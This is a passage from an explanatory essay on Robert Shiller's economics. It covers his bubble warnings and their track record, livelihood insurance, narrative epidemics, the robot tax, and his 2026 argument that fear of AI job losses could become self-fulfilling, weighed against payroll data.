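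Feedback then enlarges the effect. Early buyers make money, other people hear about it and buy too, and this raises prices again. Shiller compared the process to a Ponzi scheme, in which a swindler pays early investors with later investors' money, except that nobody has to organize it. How far prices rise depends on how strongly buyers respond. If a 10 percent rise attracts enough buyers to add another 5 percent, which leads to another 2.5 percent, and so on, prices stop rising after a total increase of about 20 percent. If each rise is as large as the one before, prices keep climbing until buyers run out of money or become too afraid to buy. The book has no estimate of how strongly buyers respond, which makes its argument hard to test.

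Stories give people a reason to believe that the gains will last. Shiller found talk of a "new era" at every major peak in American share prices of the twentieth century, from the large corporate mergers of 1901 to the internet. He later compared the spread of such stories to an epidemic. New technologies sometimes do justify higher prices, so a story's popularity is a reason to check the numbers but can't show that the price is wrong.

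The second edition, in 2005, added housing. Shiller combined several sources into an index of American home prices going back to 1890. According to the summary in Gerardi, Foote and Willen's *Reasonable People Did Disagree* (2010), he found that inflation-adjusted home prices were about the same in the mid-1990s as in the late 1890s, having fallen sharply after the First World War and recovered in the 1940s. They then rose 72 percent between 1997 and early 2005. Changes in population, building costs and interest rates did not match this rise.

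The older part of the index is less reliable than the recent part. For 1934 to 1953, Shiller relied on asking prices that his research assistants copied from old newspapers. For the next two decades he used the home-price component of the official consumer price index, which many economists had criticized. Prices may therefore have risen somewhat more before 1975 than his chart shows, but errors in the old data can't explain the jump after 1997.

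### The warnings and what happened next

On December 3, 1996, Shiller and Campbell told the Federal Reserve Board that share prices were too high. Two days later its chairman, Alan Greenspan, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices up too far. The Standard and Poor's 500 index, then near 750, kept rising for more than three years and peaked at 1,527 in March 2000. At the bottom of the crash that followed, in October 2002, it was still at 777. An investor who had sold on the day of the meeting and held Treasury bills would have been somewhat ahead by then, but only after six years, during which the market had doubled.

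Shiller's book *Irrational Exuberance* came out in the same month that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked. By October 2002, the index had lost almost 80 percent of its value. The book was his best-timed warning, though the timing was partly luck, since he had held much the same view since 1996.

Shiller's record on housing is more mixed than his reputation. In August 2003, Case, Quigley and Shiller (2003) saw signs that the market was beginning to cool, but the boom continued for more than two years. In another paper that year, Case and Shiller found that income alone explained home prices almost completely in more than forty states. The eight exceptions included California, Massachusetts and New York. They expected prices to fall in some cities, but wrote that "a nationwide drop in real housing prices is unlikely" and that local declines would probably come at different times.

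This was a serious mistake, because prices fell nearly everywhere at once. It is worrying because the inference was reasonable given their data, which put Arizona and Nevada among the stable states from 1985 to 2002. Gerardi and colleagues later identified Phoenix and Las Vegas as the markets that had most resembled a bubble, although both cities had plenty of land to build on.

By June 2005 Shiller had become much more pessimistic. *Bubble, Bubble, Where's the Housing Bubble* quotes his warning of "a bubble of unprecedented proportions that probably will end ugly", and he suggested that real home prices might fall by 50 percent over ten years. In the new edition of his book, he warned that falling prices could bankrupt many households and then financial institutions. National prices peaked in 2006, less than a year after his June warning. They fell by almost 32 percent, or around 40 percent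 after inflation, which was less than he had suggested. The mortgage losses helped to cause the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

He was slower to see the recovery. In September 2012, Shiller, Case and Thompson found no "unambiguous" sign of a strong one, according to Treasury & Risk's *Shiller Data Question Housing Revival Power* (2012). Prices had already started rising, and they rose more than 10 percent in 2013.

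In the third edition of *Irrational Exuberance*, published in early 2015, Shiller warned about shares and long-term bonds, and about home prices in many countries. Over the next ten years, American shares roughly tripled and home prices also rose a great deal. Bonds did well until 2020, then lost heavily when interest rates rose in 2022.

Fama has complained that Shiller "has been consistently pessimistic about prices", so a crash will eventually seem to prove him right. This is a fair objection to any warning without a date. Gerardi and colleagues add that economists who called a housing bubble years before the peak lost credibility as prices kept rising. They also argue that economic theory gives little guidance on the correct price of a house. As with the CAPE, the historical average for home prices may no longer apply, and respectable economists disagreed in 2005 about whether it did.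 Some investors who bet against mortgages in 2006 made fortunes by assuming that home prices would return to their old trend, though they could not have been certain of this from the data.

Shiller has never claimed to know when a market will turn. In an August 2014 *New York Times* column, he wrote that the CAPE was never meant to show exactly when to buy and sell, and that the market could stay expensive for years. His research suggests judging such warnings after about ten years. By that standard, his 1996 warning was wrong, since share prices were well above their 1996 level in 2006, even after inflation. His 2000 warning was right, because shares were cheaper in March 2010 than at the peak. His 2005 warning about housing was also right, since real home prices were lower in 2015. His 2015 warning was wrong about American shares and homes but right about bonds.

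## Economic narratives, automation and AI

Shiller's best-known warnings were about shares and houses, but most households depend far more on their pay than on either. Hardly anyone can insure against their trade becoming worthless mid-career the way homeowners can insure against fire. Shiller began by trying to design such insurance, and the subject later led him to write about robots and AI.

### Insuring livelihoods

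In *The New Financial Order*, Shiller (2003) proposed six new ways to share economic risks, including livelihood insurance, which would pay out if incomes in a person's occupation fell over the long run. Guaranteeing people's incomes would give them less reason to work hard, a problem insurers call moral hazard. To address this, Shiller proposed basing the payments on an index of average income in the occupation. If violinists' average income fell from $60,000 to $45,000, every insured violinist would receive the same payment, however much she earned herself, so she would still have a financial reason to practice. The insurer would sell the risk to investors around the world, who could offset it with unrelated risks such as the incomes of South African wine producers.

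He also proposed inequality insurance, in which a government would fix the amount of inequality in advance instead of fixing tax brackets. Taxes on the rich would then rise automatically if incomes became more unequal. Ten years later, on the day he won the Nobel prize, he called rising inequality the most important problem of the time and still supported a plan, adopted in advance, to raise taxes on the rich if it got worse (Christoffersen, 2013, *Nobel-winning Yale economist says inequality a problem in U.S.*).

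The Times Higher Education review *Brave new idea spurs David to harness Goliath* objected that livelihood insurance would prop up bad violinists and attract too many people to pleasant professions. Tying payments to an index of average pay in the profession largely solves the first problem, because playing badly doesn't increase a violinist's payment. Overcrowding is harder to prevent, because if the insurance draws more people to the violin, average pay falls and the insurer has to cover the loss.

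No robust market has developed. *Toward Livelihood Insurance*, a later law article, attributes this partly to buyers' difficulty in judging what such a policy is worth, and partly to the lack of legal protection for financial inventions. Without that protection, rivals could copy a product that a company had spent years designing.

### How a story spreads

In a recession, many people decide at about the same time to put off buying a car or hiring an assistant. Economists have long studied how one person's cutback reduces another person's income. In *Narrative Economics*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association in January 2017, Shiller (2017) argued that they should also study what people were telling each other before the cutbacks began. An economic narrative is a story, whether true, false or a mixture, that spreads through a population and can change what people buy,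 save, invest in or vote for.

He borrowed a model of disease that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. It divides the population into people who haven't heard the story, people who are telling it, and people who have lost interest. If $s$ is the share who have yet to hear it and $i$ is the share telling it, then

$$\frac{di}{dt} = c\,s\,i - r\,i,$$

where $c$ is the contagion rate and $r$ is the rate of forgetting. The story spreads as long as it gains new tellers faster than old ones lose interest.

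If $c$ is 0.5 a week and $r$ is 0.1, then at first, when almost nobody has heard the story, 1,000 tellers recruit about 500 more in a week, while 100 lose interest. As the story spreads, tellers increasingly meet people who already know it. When only 20 percent of the population has not heard it, 1,000 tellers recruit just 100 people a week (0.5 × 0.2 × 1,000), and 100 still lose interest. The number of tellers peaks at this point, at about 48 percent of the population. The story then fades, although neither rate has changed, and fewer than 1 percent of people never hear it.

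Small differences in the contagion rate matter most when it is close to the forgetting rate. With a forgetting rate of 0.1, a story eventually reaches 31 percent of the population if its contagion rate is 0.12, and 51 percent if it is 0.14. A slightly more contagious version of an old story can therefore make it famous. Growth may be slow at first, so the cause of the epidemic may be years in the past by the time anyone notices it. The equation has no term for whether a story is true, and Shiller concluded that an idea's long-run influence is no evidence that it is correct.

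The model is more useful for describing epidemics than for predicting them, because nobody knows how to measure a story's contagion rate before it takes off. A Cato Institute book reviewer wrote "we don't know" why stories go viral, and Shiller largely agrees, comparing the problem to predicting which films will succeed. The model does predict that mentions of a story will rise and then fall, but this is a weak test because almost anything that comes into fashion and goes out again would show the same pattern. In Shiller's charts, Rubik's Cube shows it, as do several economic theories.

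### Counting words

Shiller tracked stories over time by counting words in two databases. He used ProQuest to find the percentage of each year's newspaper articles that contained a phrase, and Google Ngrams to find the phrase's share of all words in books.

One of his examples was the Laffer Curve, a diagram of the claim that above a certain tax rate, raising the rate further brings in less money. The economist Arthur Laffer supposedly drew it on a napkin at a Washington restaurant in 1974, though he later said he couldn't remember the event. Hardly anyone noticed the curve until a journalist, Jude Wanniski, published the napkin story in 1978. Newspaper mentions then rose quickly and peaked in 1981. During the Reagan presidency, the top rate of federal income tax fell from 70 to 28 percent. Shiller pointed out that even if the napkin story contributed only a little to tax cuts of that size,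 it would have had a huge effect on the economy, though he didn't claim to know how much it had contributed.

He also offered a new explanation for the depression of 1920–21, when American consumer prices fell by 16 percent in a year. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had blamed the Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates sharply in early 1920. Shiller found that the word "profiteer", which had barely existed before 1912, became common late in the First World War and afterwards. One senator told consumers in January 1920 that profiteers were "more dangerous than Reds". Many people also expected prices to fall back to their 1913 level. Shiller suggested that shoppers put off purchases, partly from anger at profiteers and partly to wait for lower prices, and that this helped cause the depression.

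Word counts can't show that the stories caused any of this. When business collapses, newspapers write about the collapse, so the counts would rise even if the articles changed nobody's behavior. Shiller raised this objection himself. He knew of no controlled experiment showing that stories cause economic fluctuations, and he conceded that the association might be hard to distinguish from pure reverse causality.

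Shiller replied that a new story often starts with one person, such as Wanniski, so its timing is partly accidental and doesn't simply reflect the state of the economy. Experiments in marketing, health and charitable giving had also shown that people respond strongly to stories. And in a survey he conducted with William Goetzmann and Dasol Kim, investors thought a stock market crash was more likely if an earthquake had struck within 30 miles of them in the past 30 days. Fear of a crash can't cause an earthquake, so this is fairly good evidence that unrelated events can change people's financial beliefs. But the survey, like his earlier ones, measured only beliefs, so it doesn't show that stories can cause a recession.

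The counts are also hard to compare over time because people change the words they use. "Great Depression" appeared more often in newspapers in 2009 than at any time in the 1930s, when the name had not yet caught on.

### The robot tax

In March 2017, two months after the address, Shiller argued in *Taxing robots?* that a moderate robot tax deserved consideration, even if it was only temporary. Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, had raised the possibility of such a tax on machines or software that replace workers. Bill Gates had endorsed the idea, but most of the public reaction was hostile.

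Shiller began by noting that every practical tax discourages something. In 1927 the economist Frank Ramsey had argued that governments do the least damage by taxing all activities at different rates, so there is no reason to presume that the right tax on robots is zero. Job losses also harm people other than the employer and the worker, because a town deteriorates as a community when many people there can't support a family. Economists call such side effects externalities, and governments already tax alcohol heavily because of them.

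Shiller doubted that the obvious alternative, taxing high incomes and giving everyone a basic income, would last. Countries usually raise taxes on the rich in wartime and lower them afterward, and many people find it demeaning to live on handouts. He thought a tax on robots would be easier to accept because it doesn't appear to punish success, though people who get rich by replacing workers would still pay more.

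The tax would slow automation a little and raise money for wage insurance, which typically covers part of the loss when someone has to take a worse-paid job. If a worker goes from $50,000 a year to $35,000, a policy that covers half the loss pays $7,500 a year for a fixed period. Slowing automation would also hold back productivity, because the machines that replace workers raise it, but a temporary tax would limit this effect.

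The former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis answered Gates in *Taxing robots won't work, says Yanis Varoufakis*, arguing that nobody could define what to tax. He imagined a farmer who replaces Ken, the driver of his harvester, with a robot called Nexus. The farmer could pay the income tax Ken used to pay, but nobody knows how Ken's salary would have changed over the years, and some new machines will never have had a human operator. A tax on robot sales wouldn't work either, because manufacturers would build Nexus into the harvester. The harvester also replaced far more workers than Nexus did, so it is hard to justify taxing the robot and exempting the harvester. A consistent government would have to tax all machinery, which few people want.

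This is a strong objection. Shiller acknowledged that "robot" is ambiguous but never defined it. AI makes the problem worse because it often arrives as a new feature in software a company already uses. Varoufakis preferred to put a fixed portion of companies' new share issues into a public trust and pay everyone a dividend from it. His scheme avoids the problem of definition, but it would pay everyone, whereas wage insurance would direct the money to people who had lost their jobs.

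### Old fears of new machines

In 2019, Shiller expanded the address into a book, also called *Narrative Economics*. Two of its chapters follow the fear that machines will replace workers, which he traced to Aristotle, who imagined looms that wove by themselves. According to the extract in Bloomberg Businessweek (2019), the story spread especially well during depressions, when unemployment was high. The same pattern would appear if unemployment caused the fear, which is a problem for Shiller's theory.

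Economists have had the fear too. In *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now*, Shiller (2019) gave the example of David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, who had assumed that whatever increased the income of landlords and capitalists would also increase a country's total income. In 1821, ten years after the Luddites began smashing textile machines in England, Ricardo added a chapter to his main book saying he had been wrong. If new machinery lets a farmer replace hired men with horses, he can increase his profits by feeding more horses with the food that once went to the men, who then go hungry.

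The fear returned in the 1920s and 1930s, when the phrase "technological unemployment", meaning job loss caused by machines or software replacing people, spread rapidly in books. After his own book came out, Shiller told Business Insider that Stuart Chase's *Men and Machines* had popularized the idea shortly before the Depression. He also suggested that fear of AI might help trigger the next recession.

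Another wave came in the 1960s, under the name "automation". Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, wrote in 1966 that machines might take over the jobs of doctors, corporate presidents and professors. Robert Theobald, who wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income, was briefly better known than Samuelson but is almost forgotten today. By 1965 there was a book called *The Automation Hysteria*.

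Neither wave ended in permanent mass unemployment. The English economist Alfred Marshall had given the standard explanation in 1890, which was that machinery eliminates some tasks but creates others by making production larger and more complex. Shiller accepted that this had usually happened, but warned that it is "not a theorem in basic economics", so workers could still see their fortunes collapse, as Ricardo had feared. The false alarms of the past two centuries were about looms, tractors and early computers, so they don't show what would happen with a machine that could also do most of the new tasks.

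Much of the paper is about the quality of jobs rather than their number. People who lose a job to a machine usually find another, but it may be duller or less respected. Economists' models generally treat work as a burden that people accept in order to consume. Shiller contrasted this with a farmer who wrote in a Connecticut newspaper in 1785 that he had thought of selling his farm but had come to love it. The farmer was proud of his independence and liked it when his wife sat under the trees and praised his straight furrows. If a machine took over the plowing, a government check could replace his income but not his pride in his work.

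This led Shiller back to his proposals of 2003. He noted that Americans strongly support Social Security, the public pension system, even though it moves money from richer people to poorer ones, because workers pay into it and feel they have earned their pensions. He now thought "inequality insurance" sounded too much like charity, and suggested "human capital insurance" or even "Social Security Part B". A new name would not solve the original scheme's incentive problems, but a better story might persuade people to pay for it.

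### The 2026 essay on fear of AI

On June 22, 2026, *The New York Times* published Shiller's guest essay "This Doommaxxing Has Got to Stop", in which he agreed that AI could lower employment. But according to Fox Business' *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*, he didn't necessarily blame the technology and worried more about the fear it was generating.

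His argument starts from how common that fear has become. He cited a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. People who expect to lose their income spend less, and businesses that expect to sell less hire fewer workers. If millions of people do this, the fear can cause the unemployment they were afraid of, even if AI itself replaces few workers.

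Shiller believes that economic fears became self-fulfilling in the 1930s. In *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy*, Roytburg (2026) reports Shiller's argument that the crash alone couldn't have caused the Great Depression, because only about 2 percent of American households owned shares in 1929. In Shiller's account, consumer spending collapsed because people were suddenly unsure of their future income. But the 2 percent figure doesn't establish that fear was the main cause. Other economists blame bank failures, the Federal Reserve or the gold standard, none of which required many households to own shares. In his 2017 address, Shiller himself considered a combination of causes most likely.

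He also mentioned the recession of 1957–58, which journalists called the "Automation Recession" but later observers saw as an ordinary downturn. This is good evidence that people blame machines too readily, but weaker evidence that fear of automation is dangerous, because the economy recovered quickly even though that fear grew in the following years.

His best evidence was a recent paper on a 1935 radio talk by President Franklin Roosevelt, which found that spending rose more in cities where more people could hear the talk. Comparing cities with different exposure to the same talk is much more informative than counting words nationally. However, Roosevelt used the talk to promote public works and Social Security, so listeners may have been responding to the policies as well as to his reassuring tone. In 2026, Shiller saw no leader like Roosevelt in Washington, so he appealed to the leaders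 of Silicon Valley to stop promoting frightening stories about their own products, reminding them that a recession would hurt sales.

If fear is reducing employment by reducing spending, jobs should disappear wherever people spend less, such as at restaurants and car dealerships. If AI is replacing workers directly, the losses should be concentrated in the occupations where it can do the work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study, provides some of the best data for distinguishing between these two explanations. It uses monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms.

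Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI it rose by about 4 percent. So there was no sign of a general collapse, whether from AI or from fear of it. (The sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, which probably makes the growth look better than it was.)

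Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. Most of the difference came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to automate tasks.

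This pattern fits direct replacement better than a general loss of consumer confidence, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data.

A different version of Shiller's argument could also explain much of the pattern. Employers hear stories too, and a manager who has read that AI will soon write all the code may stop hiring junior programmers before the software can replace them. Payroll records would look the same whether AI had replaced those programmers or managers only expected it to. The timing doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because the gap grew from 15 to 19 percent between July 2025 and June 2026, while the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose from 56 to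 70 percent in the year to March 2026. Researchers would need to compare hiring at firms that use AI heavily with hiring at firms whose managers have only heard about it.

Three weeks after Shiller's essay, many prominent economists issued the kind of warning that he thought could do harm. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, the lead author of the payroll study, and three colleagues organized the statement, which more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed when it appeared on July 13. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number at nearly 2,000 a few days later. The signatories warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. The risks they listed included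 large-scale job displacement, Fortune (2026) reported.

The statement is compatible with the payroll data because it is about what AI may do in the next decade, while the data cover the period up to June 2026. The statement shows that many serious economists think past recoveries are a poor guide to AI, though it contains no new evidence of job losses. If these economists are right, calming the public would not prevent most of the damage.

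Shiller's proposals also depend on people taking the danger seriously. Insurance has to be in place before the loss, and few voters would pay for protection against a risk they had never heard of. The signatories asked for preparation, as Shiller had since 2003. A warning that comes with a plan to protect people's incomes may frighten them less than a prediction that their jobs will vanish, though nobody has tested whether the difference would change how much they spend.
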